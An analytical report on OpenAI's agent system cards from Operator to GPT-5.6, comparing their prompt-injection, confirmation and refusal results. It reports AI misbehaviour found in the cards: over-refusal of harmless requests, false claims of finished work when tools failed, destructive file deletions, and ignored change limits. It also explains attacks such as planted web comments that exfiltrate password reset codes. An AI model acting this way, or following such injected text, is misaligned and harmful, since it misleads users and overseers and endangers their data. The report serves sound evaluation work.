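On 23 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced in an addendum to its o3 and o4-mini system card that it was replacing the model behind Operator with a version of o3. The API kept the older model, based on GPT-4o, so the January card still described the model that developers used. People who used Operator itself also needed the five-page addendum, in which OpenAI mostly referred them to the January card for safeguards and to the o3 card for dangerous capabilities.

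OpenAI repeated several of the January tests on the new model.

| Measure | Operator based on GPT-4o | Operator based on o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation when needed | 92% | 94% |
| Susceptible to prompt injection | 23% | 20% |
| Refused illicit activities | 97% | 100% |
| Refused prohibited financial activities | 97% | 100% |
| Refused searches for sensitive personal data | 100% | 100% |
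| Wrongly refused harmless requests | 30% | 13% |

The clearest improvement was in over-refusal, which fell by more than half while refusals of harmful tasks rose or held steady. The January card had not included the older model's 30% rate, because it reported over-refusals only for chat prompts. The other gains are small. A difference of three percentage points on 31 injection scenarios is about one scenario, and chance could also explain the rise in confirmations from 92% to 94%. A more useful result is that Operator now asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test, the category in which the egg purchase had gone wrong. OpenAI had not given a January figure for that category, so the size of the improvement is unknown. OpenAI also reviewed nine scenarios by hand for leaks of private data and found what it called a low level of residual risk.

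The addendum appears to use the wrong model's score when it compares the new Operator with the old one on StrongREJECT, an academic jailbreak test. It gives 0.97 for the new Operator and 0.37 for the old one, but in the January card 0.37 was GPT-4o's score and Operator scored 0.66. The January scores also came from a stricter measure, which counted only the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques, so part of the increase probably comes from a change of measure.

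In another case, OpenAI could not make a comparison. It created a new test for requests involving restricted personal data after January, but its systems had since changed too much for it to run new tests of this kind on the older Operator. To compare successive agents, a company has to keep the old ones working, or at least run new tests on them before it retires them.

OpenAI did not report repeating the 100-prompt error test, so there is no public estimate of how often the o3 version made mistakes before any safeguard intervened. It said the monitor, which it called the "primary layer of defense" against prompt injection, was unchanged since January, but gave no new results for it. Since the monitor checks screenshots, changing the agent's model would not alter its score on the old attacks. That score does not show whether the monitor would detect attacks invented in the four months since,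 and OpenAI had predicted in January that attackers would invent new ones.

The frontier-risk ratings came from the o3 card, which put o3 below the High threshold for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI checked that the Operator version scored lower than o3 on biological tests, but reported no new run of the autonomy tasks, such as renting a graphics processor. In January, Operator had failed many of these tasks because it misread text on the screen and edited code clumsily. A stronger model might have overcome those weaknesses, although OpenAI noted that the new version still had no built-in terminal or coding environment. Less than two months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) replaced the addendum's results with measurements for Operator's successor.

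### The deep research card

OpenAI published a second standalone agent card in February 2025, for deep research, an agent that spends up to half an hour searching the web and then writes a report with citations. Unlike Operator's card, this one came out after the product. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced the launch for Pro subscribers on 2 February, and the card followed 23 days later, on 25 February. Willison's *Deep research System Card* (2025) notes that OpenAI extended access to its $20-a-month Plus plan the same day.

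OpenAI wrote that it had done rigorous safety testing before the launch and ran more human and automated tests before the wider release. But paying customers had the agent for more than three weeks before they could read any of the results in a system card. In the Fortune article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) cited the delay as an example of AI companies failing to publish timely safety reports.

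The card describes in detail how OpenAI tested five kinds of prompt injection, which aimed to make the agent add a phrase such as "hacked" to its answer, advertise a website, name a random location or produce an irrelevant translation. Before the safety training, about 3% of roughly 1,000 text attacks succeeded, as did about 11% of 161 attacks that involved images. Afterwards, two of 1,166 attempts succeeded. The higher starting rate for images matters for agents like Operator, which see web pages only as screenshots.

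Operator's 23% is not directly comparable with deep research's much lower rate, because OpenAI chose scenarios for Operator that had succeeded against earlier versions, whereas most of the attacks on deep research failed even before the extra training. The possible damage also differed. Deep research could not buy anything, and OpenAI was mainly worried about false answers and stolen data. To prevent data theft, it stopped the agent from constructing its own web addresses, which an attacker could have used to send a password out of the conversation. The published attack tests cover manipulated answers but not data theft, so they don't measure how well that restriction worked.

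On privacy, Operator's system card compares the finished agent with a version it calls "rails free". On 55 handwritten prompts about personal data, the finished agent followed OpenAI's policy 96% of the time and the other version 69%. On 200 synthetic prompts, the scores were 98% and 78%. The card doesn't define "rails free", but the gap presumably reflects a blocklist and other protections around the model. The card doesn't compare the two versions on the same prompts for refusals or blocked websites.

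OpenAI rated deep research Medium in all four frontier-risk categories, the first time it had rated a model Medium for cybersecurity. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. Unlike with Operator, OpenAI could not reuse ratings from the underlying model's card, so it had to run the full set of frontier tests on the agent. By the time OpenAI moved Operator to o3 in May, o3 had a card, and OpenAI could use its ratings for Operator.

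## July 2025: the ChatGPT agent system card

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and its system card on 17 July 2025, eight weeks after it moved Operator to o3. The agent ran on a new model from the same family as o3. It combined deep research's long searches and written reports with Operator's visual browser. It also added a terminal for running code, and connectors that let it read data from services such as Gmail and Google Drive. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggests asking the agent to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. The agent could look up recipes in a text-only browser, check the user's calendar through a connector and fill a shopping basket in the visual browser, all on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI.

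This combination made prompt injection more dangerous. ChatGPT agent could read a hostile web page and a private inbox in the same session, then send data out through the browser. The agent also reached more people than Operator, whose first users paid $200 a month, because OpenAI offered it on the $20 Plus plan as well. OpenAI acknowledged in its launch post that the agent's "overall risk profile is higher", even with the new safeguards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a blunter warning on launch day than either the post or the card, calling the agent "not something I'd yet use for high-stakes uses", as PC Gamer reported.

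### A model card with a product section inside it

The card opens with tests that OpenAI generally ran on its new models at the time, covering disallowed content, jailbreaks, factual errors, image inputs, languages and social bias. OpenAI mostly compares the agent with o3 in these tests. On difficult conversations that resembled real use, the agent gave safe answers more often than o3 in all 11 categories. For requests about non-violent crime, for example, o3 answered safely 73.9% of the time and the agent 82.6%. These results concern what the model writes in a conversation, so they are weak evidence of what it will do on a shopping site.

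Some of the general tests were poorly suited to an agent. One test consists of short factual questions, and since the agent can always browse the web, OpenAI compared it with a version of o3 that could browse too. The agent answered 91.4% correctly and o3 95.4%. OpenAI examined the gap by hand and found cases where the agent's longer research had turned up possible errors in the expected answers. The card also confusingly uses "prompt injection" for two kinds of attack. In one of the general tests, the user tries to trick the model into saying "access granted", while in the product section the attacker is a website and the user is the victim. Anthropic's October 2024 addendum had blurred the same distinction.

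The product section comes next, followed by a paragraph on red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers. The rest of the card is several times as long as the product section and covers catastrophic risks, mostly biological ones. Even there, some results depended on the harness. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested the agent through the ChatGPT interface. Partway through, the agent stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's on the questions being tested at the time. A reader who only wants to know whether the agent might leak their email will find whatever answer the card has in the short product section.

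### Risks and safeguards in the product section

OpenAI organised the product section around three risks that correspond to those in the Operator card: hostile websites, model mistakes and harmful users. For each, it described the danger, listed safeguards and reported tests.

| Risk | Safeguards | Published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Training, monitors and filters, confirmations, watch mode, terminal limits, disabled memory | Four tests of the trained model |
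| Mistakes | Confirmations, watch mode | Confirmation recall, eight manual tests on private data |
| Harmful requests | Training to refuse, watch mode, blocked sites, review of accounts | Three refusal tests, ten manual tests |

Watch mode worked much as it had in Operator, and once a sensitive site triggered it, it stayed on for the rest of the task. OpenAI also listed watch mode as a safeguard against harmful requests but didn't explain how it would help. A fraudster would be willing to supervise the agent, so the main benefit in that case is presumably that one person can't leave dozens of agents running unattended.

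The terminal could make only GET requests, the kind a browser uses to fetch a page, and only to download images or certain datasets, such as official government data. Without the download limit, an attacker could send stolen information out in a web address, as with deep research. OpenAI also turned off ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts from earlier conversations, so that an attacker could not use the agent to extract them. It also blocked websites associated with harmful or illegal activity. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the blocklist covered connectors as well as the browser, and companies could ask OpenAI to block more sites.

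The card has no test results for any of these four safeguards. This hardly matters for memory and the terminal, because the product enforces the limit and an agent can't leak memories it can't read. But watch mode depends on the product recognising that a site is sensitive, and the card doesn't report how often it does. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, describes trying watch mode that October in Atlas, OpenAI's new browser with the agent built in. He tried it on GitHub and an online banking site, and both times the agent carried on after he switched to another application. His two attempts are not evidence about the July product, because Atlas was a different harness, but they show why a safeguard that relies on recognising websites needs a published success rate.

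OpenAI wrote that it might later change watch mode, the terminal limits and the memory setting, so the card describes the product as it was on launch day. AI Agent Index's catalogue entry, *ChatGPT Agent*, shows how quickly such a description can become outdated. It lists access to stored memories in one field and records in another that OpenAI disabled memory at launch. It also lists GPT-5.1 among the available models, although the card's test results come from a model related to o3.

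### Prompt injection results

For five of its 11 agent tests, OpenAI also gave results for both earlier versions of Operator. The previously published figures were not directly comparable because the injection scenarios had changed. Attacks on the o3 version of Operator succeeded 20% of the time in May's test and 11% of the time in the closest July equivalent, although OpenAI reported no change to the model between the tests.

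| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator based on o3 | Operator based on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored hostile or irrelevant instructions, text browser | 99.5% | Not given | Not given |
| Ignored hostile or irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Resisted theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Resisted theft of data the agent would have to fetch | 67% | 75% | 58% |
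| Asked for confirmation when needed | 91.0% | 92.1% | 90.8% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks | 89% | 98% | 92% |

The new agent did better than the GPT-4o Operator on four of the five measures that included a comparison, but better than the o3 Operator, which it was replacing, on only one. OpenAI did not comment on the declines. The card concludes that the company created its "strongest suite yet" of protections, which could be true of the safeguards as a whole even though the model itself had become weaker in some respects.

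The improvement was on irrelevant instructions in the visual browser, where the failure rate fell from 11% to 5%. OpenAI took these scenarios from its red teaming. The text browser's 99.5% score comes from synthetic examples, which may be easier, so the gap between the two figures is not proof that text is safer than screenshots.

The lowest score, 67%, is for what OpenAI calls active data exfiltration, in which an attacker gets the agent to find private information and then send it out. In the help page's example, a user asks the agent to choose a restaurant for a group dinner, using their calendar and recent emails. A malicious comment on a web page contains instructions to look up a password reset code in Gmail and send it to another site. In the test, 33% of these attacks succeeded against the new agent, compared with 25% against the o3 Operator. Connectors also gave the new agent access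 to more private data, so a successful attack could do more damage.

The size of the decline is uncertain because OpenAI did not publish the number of scenarios. The three percentages for this test would fit a set of only 12 scenarios, with eight, nine and seven successful defences, though many larger sets would also fit. With 12 scenarios, the new agent and the o3 Operator would differ by only one. If OpenAI had tested each agent on a separate random sample, it would have needed about 250 scenarios per agent for a gap of eight percentage points to clearly exceed chance. The safest conclusion is that the new agent showed no improvement over the o3 Operator in protecting private data. Its failure rate is worrying whatever the size of the set, because even with 12 scenarios, four attacks would have succeeded.

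OpenAI says in the card that these are all model-level results. The product also had monitors and filters, which OpenAI could update quickly when it learned of a new attack. The card doesn't give their recall or precision, though OpenAI had published both for Operator's monitor, so a reader can't estimate how well the whole product resisted attacks. If the monitors caught 99% of the active exfiltration attempts that fooled the model, about one attempt in 300 would get past both. If they caught 79%, the recall of Operator's monitor before its January update, about one in 14 would. Confirmations and watch mode would stop some of these.

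### Confirmations, refusals and small manual tests

The agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases that required it, almost the same as both versions of Operator. OpenAI described this as an underestimate because a large fraction of the recorded failures were grading errors. If half of them were, the true figure would be 95.5%. The same problem presumably affected the Operator results, so the comparison is probably fair even if all the scores are too low.

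The card reports separate results for the actions that could do the most harm. The agent asked for confirmation every time before completing a financial transaction or changing permissions on something like a shared document, and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message. The card again omits the number of cases, but the test of messages was probably large, because one failure in fewer than about 670 attempts would have rounded to 99.8% or less. Together with the overall rate of 91.0%, these results suggest that most of the agent's failures to ask came before less serious actions. This breakdown is more informative than the Operator card's, which gave only an average over 20 categories. Neither card reports how often the agent asked unnecessarily.

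The agent failed to refuse 11% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 2% for the o3 Operator. The launch post lists refusing bank transfers as a safeguard but doesn't give this failure rate. Since the agent asked for approval before every financial transaction in the other test, a user could probably stop a transfer that an attacker had requested. Confirmation is less useful when users themselves ask for a transfer that OpenAI considers too risky to delegate, because they will approve it.

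The agent also refused 98.5% of tasks that invaded someone's privacy and 97.0% of prohibited financial tasks, such as gambling. The July card gives no Operator figures for either. In May, OpenAI had reported that the o3 Operator refused 100% of prohibited financial activities, but the two tests may have used different prompts. The May addendum also reported how often Operator wrongly refused harmless tasks. The July card doesn't report this rate for the agent, so readers can't tell whether it was less cautious than Operator in general, which might explain the drop in financial refusals.

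Two of the results come from very small manual tests. The agent passed all eight tasks that carried a high risk of accidentally sharing sensitive data. It also passed all ten tests in which it had to refuse to make an important decision about someone, such as on housing or credit, based on highly sensitive personal data.

An agent that leaked data in one task out of ten would still have a 43% chance of passing all eight tests, assuming the attempts are independent. The highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect score on n tests is the one at which such a score would occur only 5% of the time:

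1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This limit is 31% for eight tests and 26% for ten. OpenAI would have needed about 300 passes without a failure to bring it below 1%. These limits hold only if the tests were a random sample of relevant tasks, but OpenAI picked eight it considered especially risky. That choice makes the perfect score more reassuring, if the testers chose well.

Small tests like these are good for finding gross failures. If the agent had typed private data into web forms most of the time, eight attempts would almost certainly have revealed it, and testers who watch each attempt can notice problems that an automatic grader would miss. But eight passes are too few to show that accidental leaks are rare. If OpenAI had described the tasks, as it did the five serious errors in the Operator card, readers could have judged how hard the tasks were.

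The July card also has no equivalent of the Operator card's error test on 100 ordinary prompts, so its chapter on mistakes reports how often the agent asked before acting but not how often it was about to do the wrong thing.

### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI hired several cybersecurity organisations to attack the agent with prompt injections, concentrating on data theft, and its own staff did the same. It did not name the organisations or report how many attacks they tried, how many succeeded or what it changed as a result. It said it left out specific attack details and updates to its safeguards "to avoid providing a roadmap for future attackers". For the same reason, the product section lists only some of the protections against prompt injection.

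This is a reasonable concern. An attacker who knows what wording a filter detects can avoid it and test the new text privately on a paid account before planting it on a website. Publishing a successful attack before every related weakness is fixed would put users at risk. A full list of safeguards would also show attackers at least which ones they had to beat.

But attackers would learn much less from totals than from examples. No one could work out how to write an attack from the share that got past the whole product, the number of attempts, or the monitors' false-alarm rate. In the same card, OpenAI published figures like these for biology, where the possible harm was far greater, without publishing the attack prompts. One of its two biological monitors, which looks for dangerous content, had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on a deliberately difficult test. Expert testers made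 110 submissions that they considered unsafe. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found seven universal attacks (jailbreaks that work across many requests), which OpenAI then fixed.

OpenAI's policies probably explain part of the contrast. Its Preparedness Framework required it to show that its safeguards were sufficient for a model rated High in biology, and the card includes a public summary of the internal report that made this case. OpenAI had no comparable requirement for risks such as the theft of a password reset code.

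### The High biological rating

ChatGPT agent was the first product that OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology and chemistry. The threshold for High is that a model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent met it, but small improvements had brought its recent models close, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. The test results were mixed. On ten difficult biology questions that required searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. In an experiment with people who had no background in biology, the agent had no large effect on their scores in two quizzes, though OpenAI had designed the study to detect only large effects. The High rating mainly concerned the underlying model's knowledge and research ability, not product features such as shopping or calendars, so it would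 have belonged in a general model card. But that model had no card of its own, so a rating with consequences for OpenAI's later models first appeared in the system card for one product.

### How outsiders read the card

News coverage focused mostly on the biological rating. Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...*, summarised the biological safeguards and mentioned near the end that the agent asks for permission before significant actions. It did not discuss prompt injection, although subscribers were far more likely to encounter a hostile web page than a biological attack.

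The technology outlet VentureBeat covered the injection tests but confused them with the biological ones. It described 16 "PhD security researchers" who had 40 hours to attack the agent. In the card, the 16 people have doctorates relevant to biosafety and were trying to extract biological information, while the 40 hours refer to separate tests of the biological safeguards by the organisation FAR.AI. VentureBeat also presented the recall of the two biological monitors as protection against attacks in general. It compared the agent's injection results only with the GPT-4o Operator, so all three looked like improvements. The card's layout made the first two mistakes easy, because a single paragraph without numbers on red teaming for prompt injection is followed by a long account, full of numbers, of red teaming for biology.

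Specialists were more positive, though mainly about biology. Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the non-profit NTI, praised OpenAI for acting before it had proof of danger and for publishing a detailed card. It added that the real test would be how the protections worked in practice, including how quickly OpenAI could detect a malicious user. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* credited OpenAI with taking precautions and UK AISI with making the product safer. It also noted that xAI had released Grok 4 the week before without any safety information, and argued that the public was relying on the goodwill of AI companies.

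The most detailed criticism came from AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, which judged the card about as good as the equivalents from Google DeepMind and Anthropic and better than those of all other AI companies. It noted that OpenAI's case for a release depended on safeguards for the first time, because the company could no longer say that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. This made gaps in the card more serious. The review called the single paragraph on security vacuous and found nothing on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It also found no sign that OpenAI had measured autonomy, though that capability was central to the company's plans for dealing with misalignment.

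The last omission is surprising for an agent card. In January, OpenAI tested whether Operator could rent a graphics processor online, among other tasks. In July, it tested AI self-improvement instead, with tasks in software engineering and machine-learning research. The AI Agent Index lists those tasks as tests of autonomy. AI Lab Watch has the stronger case, because fixing a bug in a prepared code repository doesn't show whether an agent could open an account and pay for a server.

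Critics also used the card against OpenAI. In the week after the launch, the Australian branch of the campaign group PauseAI said it had referred OpenAI to the federal police, alleging a possible breach of the country's biological weapons law. Information Age reported that the group gave OpenAI "some credit for its transparency" and asked about companies that built similar models and said nothing. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the same publication that current models revealed nothing a good internet search would not find. OpenAI's Boaz Barak had already disputed that view on social media, writing that it may have been true in 2024 but no longer was. A police complaint based on a company's own safety report gives the company less reason to write a frank one.

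ChatGPT agent was unusually well documented. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents and found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four. Across all 30, it found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related fields.

### The card after the launch

When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, its announcement mostly referred readers to the July card for prompt injection, which Willison called his biggest complaint about the launch. ChatGPT agent had worked on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, while the agent in Atlas acted inside the user's own browser, and the July results could not be used to measure the effect of that difference. The day after the launch, OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, published a longer explanation on social media and called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem".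 Willison welcomed the admission but repeated his view that in security "99% is a failing grade", because determined attackers will look for whatever still works. ChatGPT agent's best injection result, 99.5% in the text browser, was not good enough by that standard.

OpenAI published later findings outside the system card. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. In December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an automated system that searched for new attacks on the agent in Atlas. OpenAI also introduced a Lockdown Mode to limit data theft through prompt injection. According to OpenAI's help page, this mode turns agent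 mode off.

By late 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT agent and was directing users to a successor, ChatGPT Work. The old agent's help page still refers readers to the July 2025 card for information about its prompt injection safeguards.

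## August 2025 to August 2026: OpenAI's general model cards take over agent reporting

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT agent. GPT-5 was a general system with a fast model, a slower model that reasons before it answers, and a router that picks between them. It could browse the web and read connectors such as email, so hostile text could reach it. But OpenAI presented it mainly as a better tool for writing, coding and health questions, and ChatGPT agent remained a separate product with its own card. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has one short section on prompt injection and a few agent tests elsewhere, alongside long chapters on subjects such as flattery, health and biology.

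### Prompt injection in the GPT-5 card

The GPT-5 card separates two kinds of attack that OpenAI had called "prompt injection" in July. Tests in which a user tries to extract a secret or make the model say "access granted" now appear under "instruction hierarchy", which ranks OpenAI's instructions above a developer's and a developer's above a user's. The card uses "prompt injection" only for hostile text in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email.

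OpenAI tested resistance to prompt injection in browsing, tool calls and coding tasks. In the browsing test, the model had to research questions on the web while ignoring malicious instructions planted in what it read. In the tool-call test, the instructions arrived in the output of a tool such as a connector. OpenAI no longer reported data theft tests separately, although ChatGPT agent had done worst on them.

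GPT-5 did have a new safeguard against that kind of theft. As with deep research, an attacker could get the model to open a web address containing stolen data, so OpenAI switched GPT-5's browsing to cached copies of web pages as soon as the model had called a connector. Cached copies are loaded from storage, so no live request reaches the attacker even if the model tries to open the address.

The rule has limits. As OpenAI describes it, only a connector call triggers the switch, so it wouldn't protect a bank statement the user had pasted into the chat. A cached page can also still contain false instructions that distort the answer. ChatGPT agent needs live websites to book tables or buy groceries, so OpenAI could not have applied the same rule to it without removing much of what it was for. OpenAI also wrote that it might change the rule as safety training and other protections improved.

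Two outside groups spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT's connectors together with their safeguards and reported 47 findings, ten of which OpenAI considered notable. OpenAI changed some safeguards before the release and planned further work on the remaining risks. This was more than it had disclosed in July, when it gave no counts for its outside injection testing. But it did not report how many of the ten problems were still open at launch or how many attacks the groups tried, so readers can't calculate a success rate. A third outside tester, Gray Swan, ran its own injection benchmark on the model alone, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning model achieved the best result so far.

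### Broken tools and false reports

AI Lab Watch had criticised the ChatGPT agent card for containing nothing on misalignment. The GPT-5 card partly fills that gap with tests for deception, which OpenAI defines as answers that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. The earlier o3 model had sometimes reported finishing tasks it hadn't finished. False reports matter more from an agent than from a chatbot, because a user who leaves an agent to work alone may have only its final report to judge the work by.

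In one test, OpenAI gave o3 and GPT-5's reasoning model questions that required browsing, but disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors. o3 answered deceptively in 61% of cases and GPT-5 in 11%. On impossible coding tasks, the rate fell from 47% to 17%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 in similar situations and rewarded it for admitting failure, so the improvement may be smaller for failures unlike those in training.

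OpenAI also ran a monitor that checked the models' reasoning for deception in a large sample of realistic conversations. It flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On an internal set of labelled conversations, the monitor had a recall of 84% and a precision of 81%. As with Operator's injection monitor, precision would be lower in real use if deception were rarer there than in the labelled set.

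### What carried over from ChatGPT agent

OpenAI explicitly carried over two sets of tests from the ChatGPT agent card and was still running them on new models in July 2026. The first, called production benchmarks, consists of difficult conversations that resemble real use. The second combines forbidden requests with images. Both sets measure what a model writes.

Tests of what an agent does are covered less well. The GPT-5 card's chapters on safety tests and red teaming give no figures for confirmation recall, accidental leaks of private data or refusals of high-stakes financial tasks, and they don't mention watch mode. They also have no equivalent of Operator's 100 ordinary tasks, which OpenAI had already stopped reporting by July.

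This was defensible for a system that mostly answered questions, especially while the July card still covered ChatGPT agent, which could buy things. But OpenAI's safety tests compared GPT-5 with o3 and GPT-4o, so the card doesn't show whether GPT-5 resisted hostile pages better than ChatGPT agent did.

OpenAI did have ChatGPT agent available for testing, because it included the agent in biology and cybersecurity comparisons. It also revised the July result for one simulated network attack. The agent had failed all 16 attempts in July, but succeeded in one of 30 in August. These comparisons fell under the Preparedness Framework, which did not cover prompt injection or confirmations.

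### Coding agents keep separate documents

OpenAI continued to write separate documents for the models behind Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), from 15 September, covers GPT-5-Codex in seven pages. It relies on the GPT-5 card for biological risks and describes protections specific to a coding agent.

The addendum separates the safeguards trained into the model from those built into the product. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for malware and ignore prompt injections. The product ran the agent in a sandbox that, by default, blocked network access and allowed changes only to files in the user's current project. Users could loosen both restrictions by approving commands to run outside the sandbox or by allowing specific websites. OpenAI had originally given the cloud version no internet access, but users wanted to choose for themselves, partly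 because coding often requires downloading other software.

The model ignored 98% of prompt injections in coding tasks, the same as its predecessor, codex-1. OpenAI describes two kinds of attack, which tried to make the agent abandon its task or give "HACKED!" as its final answer. But the same page lists the dangers as stolen code, hidden backdoors and deleted files. A model that ignores an instruction to print a strange word might still follow a more plausible one to upload a configuration file, so the 98% figure is weak evidence about the attacks users have most reason to fear.

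OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, with sections on prompt injection and on actions that destroy data. In December it covered GPT-5.2-Codex in another addendum, *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025). The next coding model received a full document, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), on 5 February. That card includes OpenAI's usual conversational tests, but OpenAI wrote that it did not think they reflected the real risks of a model meant for coding, which is a good argument for keeping a separate document.

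The February card says that a coding agent given an instruction such as "clean the folder" may run a command that permanently deletes the user's files. OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found changes the user had made during the task. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the agent for leaving those edits alone. It also instructed the agent in one version of the product to ask about conflicts before continuing.

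On a test of whether the agent preserves such changes, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 88% and GPT-5.2-Codex 76%. This was the closest test in OpenAI's newer documents to Operator's test of ordinary mistakes, though it covered only one kind of mistake in one kind of work. Prompt injection no longer had its own section in the chapter on training the model, and OpenAI mentioned it mainly as a reason to keep network access off.

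### Confirmation tests return with GPT-5.4

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a general model card published on 5 March 2026, includes tests of both confirmations and destructive actions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use*, the model was OpenAI's first to combine those three skills. In 2025, OpenAI had needed a special model to operate a browser. Now its main model could do it, so a general card that left out computer use would have missed one of the model's main new abilities.

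OpenAI had also changed how the model decides when to ask for approval. Previously, it trained a single policy into the model. It trained GPT-5.4 to follow a written policy, which OpenAI put in the system message. Developers can also supply their own policy. For example, a company whose agent files invoices might let it submit routine forms without asking. OpenAI wrote that using a written policy let it correct problems quickly, and that users might one day be able to set stricter rules.

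The change makes the test results harder to apply. A confirmation score now describes a model combined with a set of instructions that the card does not include. OpenAI can revise those instructions without releasing a new model, and a developer's agent may follow different rules. The card has no results for how faithfully the model follows a developer's policy, or for what it does when that policy conflicts with OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions.

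OpenAI kept the same three categories in the cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

| Asked for confirmation before | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| High-stakes communication | 100% | 99% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Actions in the general test | 94% | 91% | 94% | 94% | 93% |

These figures come from a new version of the test, so GPT-5.4's 94% is not directly comparable with ChatGPT agent's 91.0%. OpenAI also ran the new version on older models, so comparisons within the table are fairer. It did not give the number of cases, so a difference of one or two percentage points may be due to chance.

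GPT-5.4's card also touches on the opposite failure, unnecessary requests for confirmation. OpenAI looked for these in a sample based on real ChatGPT conversations and classed them as a form of deception. This is closer to measuring precision than anything in the Operator or ChatGPT agent cards. But the sample was based on ordinary chats, so it doesn't show how often the model would needlessly interrupt a task such as booking a train.

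GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% of prompt injection attacks through connectors, up from 97.9% for GPT-5.2. For attacks through function calls, which are requests to outside software, the score fell from 99.6% to 97.8%. OpenAI cautioned that both tests came from the same data it had used for training, so they "don't represent a model's ability to generalize to new attacks". The 99.8% therefore shows mainly that the training worked on the kinds of attack it included, and users need protection from new ones.

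### GPT-5.5: confirmations, deletions and a disputed decline

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) followed on 23 April. The model asked for confirmation in 94% of cases on the general test, the same as GPT-5.4, and before every financial transaction. For high-stakes communication, its score fell from 100% to 98%. If the 2% failure rate held in real use and each message was independent, an agent sending 50 such messages would have about a 64% chance of sending at least one without approval. Developers could change the confirmation policy, so this estimate applies only to agents that use OpenAI's instructions.

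GPT-5.5 scored 90% on avoiding destructive actions, slightly better than earlier models. OpenAI also repeated a harder test, in which the agent works in a folder for a long time and must then undo its own changes without disturbing the user's.

| Measure | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided destructive actions | 76% | 88% | 86% | 90% |
| Undid its own changes perfectly | 9% | 1% | 18% | 52% |
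| Preserved the user's work | 18% | 8% | 53% | 57% |

GPT-5.3-Codex did better than its predecessor on the standard test but worse on both parts of the longer, harder one. GPT-5.5 did much better than either, but it still failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of these deliberately difficult cases. A reader who saw only the 90% score would probably trust the agent too much with a long cleanup job.

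OpenAI also tried to measure how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent for its own staff. It took records of real coding sessions, cut them off partway through and let GPT-5.5 continue with simulated tools. A monitor graded the behaviour from 0 to 4 for severity. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, almost entirely at low severity. Both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases and neither reached level 4. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which changes it could make, and started acting when the user had only asked a question.

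These rates depend on what the monitor can recognise. On 21 real transcripts that people had rated at level 3, the monitor gave a rating of level 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. To simulate unanticipated misbehaviour, OpenAI removed the description of one type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the level 3 cases at level 3 or higher. OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed cases at levels 3 and 4, so an unfamiliar problem could easily have escaped human review.

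The most worrying change was a drop in resistance to prompt injection. GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3% of known attacks through connectors, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4, so its failure rate was about 18 times as high. OpenAI did not comment on the decline. It also left out the function-call test and the warning that it had taken the attacks from its training data.

By July, however, the decline had vanished. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists GPT-5.5's score on the connector test as 100%.

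| Resisted attacks through connectors | As published in March 2026 | As published in April 2026 | As published in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 78.1% | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 96.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 100% |

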